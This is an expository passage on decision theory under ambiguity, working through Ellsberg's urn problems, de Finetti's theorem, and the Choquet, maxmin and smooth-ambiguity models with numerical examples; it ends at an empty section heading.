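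The roulette wheel can also represent a person's own random choice. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty*, consider someone who uses a random device to choose between several actions. In each state, this person faces a lottery over the results of those actions, so the random choice corresponds to an Anscombe–Aumann act. Battigalli and colleagues stress that the device's probabilities are chances, not beliefs. They also assume that the person is indifferent between two random choices that give the same distribution of results in every state.

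### Averaging over the models

So far the urn has three models and no probabilities for them. Bayesians usually add a *prior*, a probability for each model, but priors are hard to observe because people can't ordinarily bet on a model. *Classical Subjective Expected Utility* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2012) derives the prior from bets on ordinary events. It assumes, following the statistician Abraham Wald, that the decision maker knows a set of models that includes the true one. It also adds a consistency condition to Savage's axioms. Suppose all the models agree on the probability of an event E, and each makes another event F at least as probable as E. Then the decision maker must like a bet on F at least as much as a bet on E for the same prize.

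For the urn, E could be a wheel event with chance 0.25 and F the draw of a red ball. Under the condition, the person must then like the bet on red at least as much as a wheel bet with a 0.25 chance of winning. Monotonicity gave the same result when the states were the urn's possible compositions.

Cerreia-Vioglio and his co-authors prove that a person who satisfies Savage's axioms and the consistency condition ranks acts by

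V(a) = sum over models m of μ(m) × U(a, m).

Here U(a, m) is the expected utility of act a if m is the true model, and μ(m) is the prior probability of m. The proof starts from Savage's theorem, which gives the person a probability for every event. The consistency condition then makes these probabilities a weighted average of the models' probabilities, with the prior as the weights. The result requires a finite set of models, each of which must allow any event to be divided into smaller ones of any desired probability. An urn with two colours doesn't allow this by itself, but adding a fine enough wheel would.

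The name *classical subjective expected utility* refers to classical statistics, which also starts from a given set of models. If the set contains only one model, the formula is von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility with known chances. At the other extreme, each model may give probability one to a single state, so all the uncertainty is about which model is right. Marinacci imagines seismologists who disagree about how violently the ground will shake but are each certain of their own answer.

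If the three compositions are equally likely, the bet on red is worth

1/3 × 0.25 + 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.5.

We can reach the same number by averaging the chances first. The *predictive probability* of an event is its average probability across the models, weighted by the prior. For red this is 0.5, which gives the bet an expected utility of 0.5. This works for every act, so someone who follows the formula needs only the predictive probabilities to choose, and is indifferent between a bet on red from this urn and the same bet on an urn known to hold 50 red balls.

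The averaging removes a lot of information. An urn that is entirely red or entirely black, with equal probability, has a predictive probability of 0.5 for red. So does an urn of 100 balls that might hold 49, 50 or 51 red ones, if 49 and 51 are equally likely. Marinacci makes this point with similar examples and doubts that people treat such cases alike, or that they should. An experiment by Daniel Ellsberg gives one reason for the doubt.

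The reduction to a single set of probabilities is a special feature of expected utility. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2026) represents aleatoric uncertainty with models and epistemic uncertainty with a probability over those models. The expected value of a mixture of distributions is the same mixture of their expected values, so it makes no difference whether one averages over the models before or after computing expected values. Other ways of valuing a risk, such as expected shortfall, lack this property. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst *x*% of outcomes, and banking regulators use it as the standard measure of market risk.

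Suppose a bet loses $100 if the ball is black and nothing if it is red, and a bank measures expected shortfall as the average loss over the worst half of outcomes. With 25 or 50 red balls, at least half of the draws are black, so the expected shortfall is $100. With 75 red balls, a quarter of the draws are black, which is half of the worst half, so the expected shortfall is $50. The average of the three figures is about $83, but the predictive probability of black is 0.5, which gives an expected shortfall of $100. A bank that used the average would therefore rate the urn of unknown composition as safer than one known to be half red. Van Oosten and Wang show that, in general, the averaged shortfall falls as beliefs about the models become more spread out, whereas a dislike of ambiguity would require it to rise.

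### When bets reveal the prior

We learn very little about the person's prior from a matching chance of 0.5 for red. They may be certain that the urn holds 50 red balls, or certain that it holds either 25 or 75, with each equally likely. Any prior that gives 25 and 75 the same probability leads to the same matching chance.

A second draw separates these cases. Suppose that someone draws a ball, puts it back, mixes the urn and draws again, and that a new bet pays $100 if both balls are red. With 25 red balls the chance of winning is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, with 50 it is 0.25, and with 75 it is 0.5625. Averaging these with three different priors gives:

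| Prior | Probability of red on one draw | Probability of red on both draws |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 50 red | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 25, 50 or 75 red, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.2917 |
| 25 or 75 red, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.3125 |

Two reds are more likely when the composition is in doubt than when the urn is known to hold 50 red balls, because having 75 red balls raises the chance of two reds by more than having 25 lowers it. If a person's matching chance is 0.5 for one red and q for two, they assign probability 8 × (q − 0.25) to 25 red balls, the same probability to 75, and the rest to 50. A matching chance of 0.2917 for two reds therefore implies a prior of one third for each composition.

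Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that preferences determine the prior if and only if the models are *linearly independent*, meaning that no model's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others', where the weights may be negative. With one draw, an equal mixture of the models for 25 and 75 red balls gives the same chances as the model for 50, so no bet on the draw can distinguish them. With two draws, the chance of two reds is 0.3125 under the mixture and 0.25 under the model for 50. To work out the prior, an observer must also know which models the person has in mind. Otherwise, the observer can infer only the predictive probabilities from the bets.

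When the states are compositions, we can use a more direct method, which is to offer a bet that 75 balls are red, find its matching chance, and tip out the urn to see who has won. This is Anscombe and Aumann's procedure with the composition as the race. It works because we can inspect an urn's composition. There may be no agreed way to settle a bet on a coin's bias or the true theory of unemployment, since we can't inspect either. But when the models are linearly dependent, bets on observable events can't determine the prior, and Cerreia-Vioglio and his co-authors conclude that we have to go beyond such bets.

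An endless series of draws with replacement would reveal the composition without anyone looking inside. By the law of large numbers, the share of red balls drawn approaches 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on the composition. The event that the long-run share of red is 0.75 therefore has probability 1 under one model and 0 under the other two. When each model has such an event, with probability 1 under that model and 0 under the others, the models are linearly independent, and the person will eventually learn which one is true, provided that their prior didn't rule it out. This can happen quickly. Someone who starts with a probability of one third on each composition and sees 15 reds in 20 draws should end with a probability of about 0.93 for 75 red balls.

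A bet on a single draw is worth the same with the unknown urn as with the half-red one, but learning also makes the two urns differ over repeated draws. After one red ball from the unknown urn, the probabilities of 25, 50 and 75 change from a third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the probability that the next ball is red rises from 0.5 to about 0.58. For the urn known to be half red, it stays at 0.5. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) treats the successive draws as dependent in the person's judgement but not physically. The first ball gives the person information about the second without influencing it.

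### De Finetti's route from draws to parameters

So far we have assumed that the person begins with a set of models. De Finetti showed how the models could instead be derived from beliefs about observations. He asked what a person must believe about a series of draws if they think the order of the results carries no information. Such a person considers "red, red, black" as probable as "red, black, red" or "black, red, red", and the same holds for longer runs. A series with this property is *exchangeable*.

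De Finetti's theorem concerns exchangeable series that could go on for ever. For draws of two colours, it states that the person is certain that the share of reds will settle down to some limit θ, and that there is exactly one prior over the values of θ for which

probability of k reds and n − k blacks, in any given order = average of θᵏ × (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ under the prior.

The prior is the person's probability distribution for the long-run share. If it puts a third on each of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, then "red, red, black" has probability (0.0469 + 0.125 + 0.1406)/3, or about 0.104, as does each other ordering of two reds and a black. A person who has never considered the contents of the urn, but who judges the order of the draws irrelevant, will thus bet as if someone had picked a composition at random from a prior and then drawn from it with replacement. Fortini and Petrone warn against taking this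 as an account of what happened. Nobody picked the composition at random. It is fixed but unknown to the person, and the prior describes the person's information about it.

The theorem gives the unknown parameter a meaning in terms of observable things, which is useful for the coin because it has no contents to count. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues instead start with a given set of models, and call de Finetti's approach a "straitjacket" for problems where it is natural to assume such a set. Their approach is more natural for this urn, since the person has been told that there are three possible compositions and doesn't need an infinite series of draws to give them a meaning.

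De Finetti's theorem can fail for a finite exchangeable series. Suppose an urn holds one red and one black ball, and both are drawn without replacement. "Red, black" and "black, red" each have probability 0.5, so the series is exchangeable. But two reds are impossible, and a prior over θ, the chance of red, can give that result only if θ is certain to be 0, which would make two blacks certain. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) therefore represents finite exchangeable series as draws without replacement, and infinite ones as repeated draws with fixed chances.

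Exchangeability may also be a stronger assumption than it seems. Epstein and Seo (2010), in *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry*, argue that together with subjective expected utility it commits the person to complete confidence that the draws are all of the same kind. They accept that it is a weak requirement if it means only that the person has the same evidence about each draw. Suppose each ball comes from a different urn, and the person knows nothing about any of them. The person has the same evidence about every urn, namely none, but it doesn't follow that they should be sure that one unknown chance of red governs the whole series.

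De Castro and Al-Najjar (2009), in *A Subjective Foundation of Objective Probability*, separate the two assumptions. They turn each bet on the draws into a "parameter-based act", which gives the bet's expected utility for each value of the parameter. For the three-composition urn, the bet on one red becomes (0.25, 0.5, 0.75) and the bet on two reds becomes (0.0625, 0.25, 0.5625). These are Anscombe–Aumann acts with each lottery replaced by its expected utility. De Finetti's theorem implies that a person with exchangeable beliefs who maximises expected utility can rank bets on the draws by ranking these acts.

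De Castro and Al-Najjar prove that the translation doesn't depend on expected utility. It holds for any exchangeable preferences that satisfy a few weaker conditions, including transitivity, continuity and a form of monotonicity, even if the person can't compare every pair of bets or has no single set of probabilities. Exchangeability, in their strong sense, ensures that the parameters exist but doesn't determine whether the person has a prior over them. Two people can therefore agree that the bet on red is the act (0.25, 0.5, 0.75) but disagree about how to combine those three numbers into a single value.

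## Ambiguity as a liking for mixtures

Someone who maximises expected utility averages the three numbers, using a prior as the weights. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two problems in which many people make choices that no such average can produce. Those choices violate the independence axiom, and theorists later used the pattern of these violations to define ambiguity aversion in terms of acts and mixtures alone.

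### Ellsberg's two problems

The first problem has two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. The person can check that one urn holds exactly 50 of each colour. They know only that the other holds somewhere from 0 to 100 red balls. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour, and nothing otherwise. Ellsberg asks whether the person would rather bet on red or on black from the unknown urn, and then asks the same about the known urn. He then asks which urn they would rather draw from when betting on red, and which when betting on black.

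Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, in either urn. But they prefer the known urn to the unknown one, whichever colour they bet on. A small minority prefers the unknown urn for both colours, and some people are indifferent among all the bets.

No probabilities fit the majority's answers. Let p be the person's probability of red from the unknown urn, and q their probability of red from the known one. All the bets have the same two prizes, so the person should choose whichever bet is more likely to win. Preferring the known urn for red means p < q. Preferring it for black means 1 − p < 1 − q, or p > q, which contradicts p < q. The minority's answers lead to the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed. The argument holds whatever the person's attitude to risk, and q doesn't have to be one-half.

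Knight imagined the same comparison in 1921 and thought that a person who didn't know the proportions would have to bet as if the chances were equal. Ellsberg found that people didn't feel obliged to do so. Showing them a small sample from the unknown urn, such as one red ball and one black, made them a little less reluctant to bet on it, but they would still pay much less to bet on it than on the known urn.

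The second problem uses one urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". If they had probabilities for the colours, the first preference would imply that they consider red more likely than black. The second would imply the opposite, because yellow adds the same probability to both bets.

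This problem directly tests Savage's *sure-thing principle*, the axiom that a choice between two acts can't depend on what they pay in a state where both pay the same. The bottom two rows of the table match the top two except that yellow pays $100 instead of $0, so anyone who prefers the first row to the second should prefer the third to the fourth. But raising the yellow payment also changes which bet has a known chance of winning. A bet on red wins with chance 1/3, while a bet on black could have any chance from 0 to 2/3. Once yellow wins as well, the bet that includes black has a known chance of 2/3, while the bet that includes red could have any chance from 1/3 to 1.

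Ellsberg used *ambiguity* for a quality of a person's information about likelihoods that depends on the information's amount, type, reliability and "unanimity". Ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if the sources conflict, as the five heart-disease calculators did. Some of the people Ellsberg questioned changed their answers when he showed them that the answers conflicted with Savage's axioms. Others, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last asked, thought it over and kept their answers.

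### The two urns as acts

We can put the first problem in Anscombe and Aumann's terms by treating the colour of the ball from the unknown urn as the state and the known urn as the roulette wheel. The table shows the chance of winning $100 in each state.

| | Unknown urn gives red | Unknown urn gives black |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red, unknown urn | 1 | 0 |
| Bet on black, unknown urn | 0 | 1 |
| Equal mixture of those two bets | 0.5 | 0.5 |
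| Bet on either colour, known urn | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two rows are the same act, so in this description, preferring the known urn means preferring to mix the two bets on the unknown urn.

Independence rules this out. The person is indifferent between the bet on red and the bet on black, so they must remain indifferent when we mix each bet equally with the bet on black. Mixing the bet on red with the bet on black gives the third row, and mixing the bet on black with itself changes nothing, so the third row must be exactly as good as the bet on black.

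The economist David Schmeidler replaced this requirement with a weaker one, which he called *uncertainty aversion*. Under this axiom, a person who is indifferent between f and g finds any mixture of the two at least as good as f. Expected-utility maximisers satisfy it because they find the mixture exactly as good, as do people who prefer the known urn, because they find the mixture better.

The mixture is attractive because it is a hedge. If the unknown urn holds 20 red balls, a bet on red has a 0.2 chance of winning and a bet on black has a 0.8 chance, so an equal mixture of the two has a 0.5 chance. If the urn holds 90 red balls, the chances are 0.9 and 0.1, and the mixture still has a 0.5 chance. Mixing the bets does not raise the chance of winning above the average for the two colours, but it makes that chance the same whatever the urn contains.

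Hedging also explains why independence fails in the three-colour problem. Gilboa and Marinacci derive the contradiction by mixing each of the bets on red and black equally with a bet on yellow. If we list the chances of $100 in the order red, black, yellow, the bet on red becomes [0.5, 0, 0.5] and the bet on black becomes [0, 0.5, 0.5]. Independence requires someone who prefers red to black to prefer the first mixture to the second. But the first is also an equal mixture of the bet on "red or yellow" and a bet that pays nothing, and the second is the same mixture with "black or yellow" in place of "red or yellow". Independence therefore also requires the person to prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", and most people don't.

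People reject the first of these steps. Mixing the bet on yellow into the bet on black is a hedge, because it turns an unknown chance of winning into a known chance of 1/3. Mixing it into the bet on red turns a known chance of 1/3 into an unknown one between 1/6 and 1/2. Mixing the same third act into both bets in the same proportion therefore makes only the bet on black less ambiguous.

Schmeidler's definition needs a roulette wheel because the wheel creates the mixtures that a person might like. Epstein (1999) notes that the definition applies only in the setting of horse races and roulette wheels. The definition also uses Fishburn's kind of mixture, in which the wheel turns after the race, whereas Howard Raiffa's objection to Ellsberg uses a coin that the person can toss beforehand.

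### Choquet expected utility

Schmeidler's own theory, which he proposed in 1982 and published in 1989, was the first general theory to allow a strict liking for mixtures. According to Gilboa and Marinacci, he was thinking about two coins, one thoroughly tested and found to be fair and one that nobody knew anything about, rather than trying to explain Ellsberg's results. A Bayesian would probably give heads a probability of one half for both coins, but for the second would do so, as they put it, "with a shrug of one's shoulders". Schmeidler wanted a measure of belief that would show this difference.

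His measure is a *capacity*, which gives each event a number between 0 and 1. An impossible event gets 0, a certain event gets 1, and an event never gets less than another event that it includes. An ordinary probability satisfies all three conditions. But the capacities of two events that can't both happen need not add up to the capacity of "one or the other". For the unknown urn, a person might have

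ν(red) = 0.3, ν(black) = 0.3, ν(red or black) = 1.

This person is sure that the ball will be red or black, but 0.4 of their belief doesn't attach to either colour.

We can't value an act by multiplying each utility by the capacity of the event that yields it and adding up, because this breaks monotonicity. Machina and Siniscalchi give an example with three states, each of capacity 0.5. An act with utilities 7, 8 and 9 would be worth 3.5 + 4 + 4.5 = 12, while an act with a utility of 10 in every state would be worth only 10, since the set of all states has capacity 1. The second act would be ranked lower even though it is better in every state.

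Schmeidler used an integral that the French mathematician Gustave Choquet had introduced in the 1950s. Number the states from the one where the act gives its best result to the one where it gives its worst, and let u₁, u₂, …, uₙ be the expected utilities of the lotteries in those states. The value of the act is

u₁ × ν(1) + u₂ × [ν(1, 2) − ν(1)] + … + uₙ × [1 − ν(1, …, n − 1)].

Each state's weight is how much the capacity rises when we add that state to all the better ones. The weights always sum to 1, which removes the problem in Machina and Siniscalchi's example. The act with utilities 7, 8 and 9 is now worth between 8 and 8.5, depending on the capacities of the pairs of states.

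For a bet on red from the unknown urn, red is the better state, so the value is 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3. A bet on black is also worth 0.3. The mixture has an expected utility of 0.5 in both states, so it is worth 0.5.

The weight of a state depends on whether it gives the better or the worse prize. An act that pays $100 on red and $40 on black, with utilities of 1 and 0.6 as before, is worth 1 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.72, so red has a weight of 0.3. If we swap the prizes, the value is still 0.72, but red now has a weight of 0.7 because it gives the smaller prize. The person acts as if the colour with the smaller prize were more likely to be drawn.

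Two acts are *comonotonic* if they rise and fall together, meaning that there is no pair of states where one act is better in the first state and the other act is better in the second. Comonotonic acts can't hedge each other. Schmeidler's *comonotonic independence* keeps the independence axiom only for three acts f, g and h of which every two are comonotonic:

f is better than g only if a mixture of f and h is better than the mixture of g and h in the same proportions.

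This fits the formula because the formula applies the same weights to acts whose payoffs rank the states in the same order, and with fixed weights it is ordinary expected utility. For example, the bet on red and the act that pays $100 on red and $40 on black are comonotonic. Their equal mixture has an expected utility of 1 on red and 0.3 on black, so it is worth 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.51, the average of the two acts' values, 0.3 and 0.72. The bets on red and black are not comonotonic, so their mixture can be worth more than the average of their values.

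Schmeidler proved that a person ranks acts by this formula if and only if their preferences satisfy the modern Anscombe–Aumann axioms, with comonotonic independence in place of independence. The preferences determine the capacity uniquely.

The theorem doesn't require the person to dislike ambiguity. With a capacity of 0.6 for each colour, a bet on either would be worth 0.6, and the person would prefer the unknown urn. Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion holds exactly when the capacity is *convex*, meaning that for any events E and F,

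ν(E or F) + ν(E and F) ≥ ν(E) + ν(F).

For red and black, this means that the two capacities must sum to at most 1 + 0 = 1, which is true of 0.3 and 0.3 but not of 0.6 and 0.6.

Machina and Siniscalchi fit the three-colour problem with a capacity of 1/3 for red, 1/6 each for black and yellow, 2/3 for "black or yellow", and 1/2 for either pair that includes red. The four bets in the table are then worth 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 and 2/3, which gives the usual choices. The capacities of red and "not red" still add up to 1, so the person treats the known proportion of red as an ordinary probability. The capacities of black and yellow add up to only 1/3, although "black or yellow" has a capacity of 2/3, because the split between those two colours is unknown.

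### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, keep ordinary probabilities but allow a person to have more than one. They suggest that someone facing the unknown urn has too little information to settle on a single probability and so considers a whole set of them. Being averse to uncertainty, this person judges each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If C is the set, the value of an act f is

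V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the sum over states s of P(s) × u(f(s)),

where u(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery that f gives in state s.

Suppose the set contains every probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7. The bet on red does worst when that probability is 0.3, so it is worth 0.3. The bet on black does worst when red has probability 0.7, so it is also worth 0.3. The mixture is worth 0.5 under every probability in the set, so its value is 0.5. The person prefers the known urn for both colours because they use a different probability to judge each bet on the unknown one.

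The theory also gives one way to combine the numbers for the urn that holds 25, 50 or 75 red balls. If the person considers every prior over the three compositions, the bet on red, [0.25, 0.5, 0.75], is worth 0.25, as is the bet on black. The mixture is again worth 0.5.

Ellsberg considered ranking bets by their worst prize, but rejected this rule as an explanation. All the bets in his problems pay nothing at worst and $100 at best, so the rule would make people indifferent between them. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is also cautious, but it takes the worst case over probabilities rather than prizes.

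Their weaker form of independence, *certainty independence*, covers only mixing with constant acts, which give the same lottery in every state. A person prefers f to g exactly when they prefer a mixture of f and a constant act x to the same mixture of g and x. Mixing with a constant act can't hedge a bet. If we mix the bet on red equally with a sure 0.5 chance of $100, the chance of winning is 0.75 if red is drawn and 0.25 otherwise. The worst case is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.4, which is the average of the two original worst cases, 0.3 and 0.5. Gilboa and Schmeidler also argue that mixtures with a constant act are easier to picture, so people are less likely to reverse their preferences when faced with them.

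The 1989 published version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper proves that the formula holds for some closed and convex set C if and only if the person's preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and monotone, and satisfy certainty independence and uncertainty aversion. A convex set of probabilities contains every average of its members. If the person strictly prefers some act to another, C is unique.

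A graph of the two-colour case shows where the set comes from. Each act is a point, with its utility on red on the horizontal axis and its utility on black on the vertical axis. For an expected-utility maximiser, the acts worth 0.5 lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the probability of red. For the person in the example, they lie on two straight pieces that meet at a corner, at the constant act [0.5, 0.5]. The slopes of these pieces correspond to probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 for red.

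1. By uncertainty aversion, the region of acts worth at least 0.5 has no dents, since any mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as they are.
2. Through any point on the edge of a region without dents, we can draw a straight line that leaves the whole region on one side. By monotonicity, the line slopes downwards or runs parallel to an axis, so it corresponds to some probability of red.
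3. This probability gives the act at that point its correct value, and gives every other act at least its correct value.
4. Certainty independence makes the edge the same shape at every level of value, so the same probabilities work for all acts.
5. If we collect these probabilities, the value of any act is the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it.

The proof for more states follows the same plan, with flat surfaces in place of lines.

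A set of probabilities can also describe the bettor whose matching chances for three horses were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The bettor may consider every assignment of probabilities that gives each horse at least its matching chance, with the remaining 0.1 divided among the horses in any way. Each ticket is then worth its matching chance. An equal mixture of the three tickets gives a one-third chance of $100 whichever horse wins. Because it is a complete hedge, it is worth more than the tickets' average of 0.3.

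### Where the two theories differ

With only two colours, the capacity of 0.3 for each gives every act the same value as the set of probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7. Schmeidler showed that any convex capacity matches a set of probabilities in this way. The set is called the capacity's *core*, and it contains all the probabilities that give every event at least its capacity. In Machina and Siniscalchi's example for the three-colour urn, the probabilities in the core are exactly 1/3 for red and anything from 1/6 to 1/2 for black. A person with that capacity bets as if the urn held between 15 and 45 black balls and the number were always the worst one for the bet.

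Not every set of probabilities is the core of a capacity, though. Suppose one tipster gives the three horses in a race probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A bettor's set contains these two opinions and every weighted average of them. The lowest probability for horse 2 is 0.3, from the first tipster, and the lowest for "horse 1 or horse 2" is 0.6, from the second.

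An equal mixture of a $100 bet on horse 2 and a $100 bet on "horse 1 or horse 2" pays $100 with chance 0.5 if horse 1 wins and with certainty if horse 2 wins. The first tipster values the mixture at 0.55 and the second at 0.5, so under maxmin it is worth 0.5. The two bets are comonotonic, meaning they never rank a pair of horses in opposite orders. A Choquet bettor whose capacity uses the lowest probability of each event must therefore value the mixture at the average of 0.3 and 0.6, which is 0.45. The maxmin bettor values it 0.05 higher because a different tipster gives the lowest value for each bet. Mixing the bets hedges against believing the wrong tipster, even though the bets are comonotonic.

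Maxmin is less flexible in representing a liking for ambiguity. Machina and Siniscalchi describe another of Ellsberg's problems, in which two urns each hold 100 balls in up to ten colours. One has ten balls of each colour, and the other has an unknown number of each. Ellsberg expected most people to prefer the known urn for a bet that loses only on red. But he thought a significant number would prefer the *unknown* urn for a bet that wins only on red, because the chance of drawing red from it might be much better than one in ten.

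Someone who regards the ten colours alike can't have the second preference under maxmin. An equal mixture of bets on all ten colours gives a 0.1 chance of winning whatever happens, and by uncertainty aversion each bet is worth at most that. A Choquet bettor can have both preferences, for instance with a capacity of 0.12 for any single colour and 0.85 for any nine. Under comonotonic independence, people can dislike ambiguity in some bets and like it in others, while Gilboa and Schmeidler assume aversion.

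### Expected utility stays on the wheel

In both theories, the value of each roulette lottery is its expected utility, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern. The capacity or the set of probabilities matters only when these values are combined across states, so the value of a constant act is the expected utility of its lottery. Someone who prefers a 0.9 chance of $40 to a 0.5 chance of $100 therefore has the same preference under all three theories, and independence still holds for mixtures of constant acts.

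Both theories depart from expected utility only for bets on the horse race. This makes them easy to compare with Anscombe and Aumann's theory, because they share its utilities and differ only in how they treat belief. But they also assume that people follow expected utility when betting on a fair roulette wheel, so neither theory fits someone who violates it there, however that person feels about urns of unknown composition.

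Gilboa derived Choquet expected utility in 1987 in Savage's setting, which has no given probabilities. The capacity therefore doesn't require the roulette wheel, but describing ambiguity aversion as a liking for mixtures of lotteries does.

### Belief or attitude?

Gilboa and Schmeidler offer two readings of a set like the one from 0.3 to 0.7. It may contain the person's own priors about the urn, which extends the Bayesian picture from one prior to many. Or it may contain the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem, in which case the theorem supports Wald's rule of choosing the method whose worst expected loss is smallest.

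The second reading gives extreme results for Ellsberg's urns. The person's information allows any chance of red from 0 to 1, so the worst case for either colour is 0, and they would trade a bet on the unknown urn for any chance of winning on the wheel, however small. In the three-colour problem, they would value "red or yellow" at 1/3, the same as red alone, although it also pays on yellow. People who find the unknown urn worse than the known one but still worth something must have a smaller set of probabilities than their information allows. They may believe that the extreme compositions won't occur, or they may only worry about them less than the theory implies.

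Choices between bets on one urn can't answer this. The table gives three accounts of the person who values each bet at 0.3.

| What the person thinks the chance of red could be | How they value a bet | Value of the bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0.3 to 0.7 | By its worst case | 0.3 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.7 × worst case + 0.3 × best case | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the best estimate | 0.6 × best estimate + 0.4 × worst case | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3 |

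The second row is the α-maxmin rule with α = 0.7, and the third is a rule that Ellsberg proposed. All three give the same value to every act that depends on the colour of the ball. Machina and Siniscalchi report a similar case for the three-colour urn. A person who allows for any number of black balls and puts a weight of 2/3 on the worst case behaves exactly like a pure maxmin bettor who allows for 20 to 40. (They print only the lower limit of 20 for black, but the match also requires a lower limit of 20 for yellow.) Someone who considers a wide range of possibilities can therefore make the same choices as a more cautious person who considers a narrower range.

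Nehring (2016) concludes more generally from such problems that a formula such as maxmin describes a class of behaviour without explaining it, though it may suggest how someone thinks, and that no formal argument can establish anything beyond behaviour from behaviour alone.

Having a set of probabilities doesn't by itself produce a liking for mixtures, either. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study people who compare two acts under each probability separately. One kind, first described by Truman Bewley, ranks f at least as high as g only if f does at least as well under every probability in the set. If the set runs from 0.3 to 0.7, they can't rank the bet on red against the mixture, because red does better under some probabilities and worse under others. Another kind ranks f at least as high as g if f does at least as well under even one probability.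 They find a bet on red as good as a 0.4 chance on the wheel and also as good as a 0.6 chance, though they prefer 0.6 to 0.4. Both kinds satisfy the full independence axiom, and neither strictly prefers hedging, but the first violates completeness and the second violates transitivity. Ellsberg's pattern comes from the set together with the cautious rule for using it.

An observer who can change the person's information has more evidence for telling the accounts apart. Suppose someone shows the person in the table that the unknown urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls, and the person takes every number in that range seriously. On the first account, the value of the bet on red rises to 0.4, the new worst case. It rises to 0.46 on both the second account (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) and the third (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4). These two accounts would give different values if the person's best estimate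 weren't in the middle of the range. But all these predictions assume that the person's caution stays the same when the information changes, an assumption that isn't part of maxmin or Choquet expected utility. Smooth ambiguity theory, which puts a prior over the probabilities and adds a separate measure of the person's attitude to them, is one attempt to supply it.

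## Separate attitudes to not knowing the chances and to chance itself

Under maxmin, a person who grows more cautious and a person who has less information can end up with the same larger set of probabilities. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, put belief and caution in separate parts of the formula. They return to a single prior over models and add a function, φ (phi), which they apply to each model's expected utility before averaging:

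V(a) = sum over models m of μ(m) × φ(U(a, m)).

As before, μ(m) is the prior probability of model m, and U(a, m) is the expected utility of act a if m is true. The function φ only has to be increasing.

Take the $100 bet on red from the urn that holds 25, 50 or 75 red balls out of 100, with each composition equally likely, and let φ be the square root.

1. The expected utility of the bet is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on the composition.
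2. The square roots of these numbers are 0.5, 0.707 and 0.866.
3. Their average, weighted by the prior, is 0.691.
4. A known chance p of $100 has expected utility p under every model, so its value is √p. The square of 0.691 is 0.478, so the bet on red is as good as a known chance of 0.478.

The bet on black has the same value, and a bet on either colour from an urn with exactly 50 red balls is worth 0.5. This person therefore prefers the known urn for both colours, as most people do in Ellsberg's first problem, even though they have an ordinary prior.

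The bet loses value because the square root rises steeply at first and then flattens. If the urn turns out to hold 25 red balls instead of 50, φ falls by 0.207, but if it holds 75, φ rises by only 0.159. A function that flattens in this way is *concave*, and the average of its values at several numbers is never more than its value at their average. Economists explain aversion to risk with a concave utility for money. Here φ is concave in expected utility, so the person dislikes not knowing which expected utility is correct. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to expected utility with the predictive probabilities. If φ curves the other way, as the square function does, the bet on red is worth 0.540 and the person seeks ambiguity.

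Marinacci doubted that people treat urns alike whenever the predictive probability is the same, and people with a curved φ don't. The table gives the known chance of winning that is as good as a bet on red when the listed compositions are equally likely.

| Possible numbers of red balls | Expected utility | φ the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 49, 50 or 51 | 0.5 | 0.49997 |
| 25, 50 or 75 | 0.5 | 0.478 |
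| 25 or 75 | 0.5 | 0.467 |
| 0 or 100 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Marinacci calls an act *crisp* if it has the same expected utility under every model the prior allows. The equal mixture of the bets on red and black is crisp, so φ can't lower its value.

If φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α, a larger α means more aversion to ambiguity, and maxmin is the limiting case as α grows. The bet on red from the three-composition urn is worth 0.479 with α = 1, 0.351 with α = 10 and 0.261 with α = 100. As α increases further, the value approaches 0.25, which is the bet's value under the worst of the three compositions. For any finite α, the curves that join equally good acts on a graph are smooth, without the corner that maxmin produces. This smoothness gives the theory its name and lets economists use calculus.

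### One utility for lotteries and another for models

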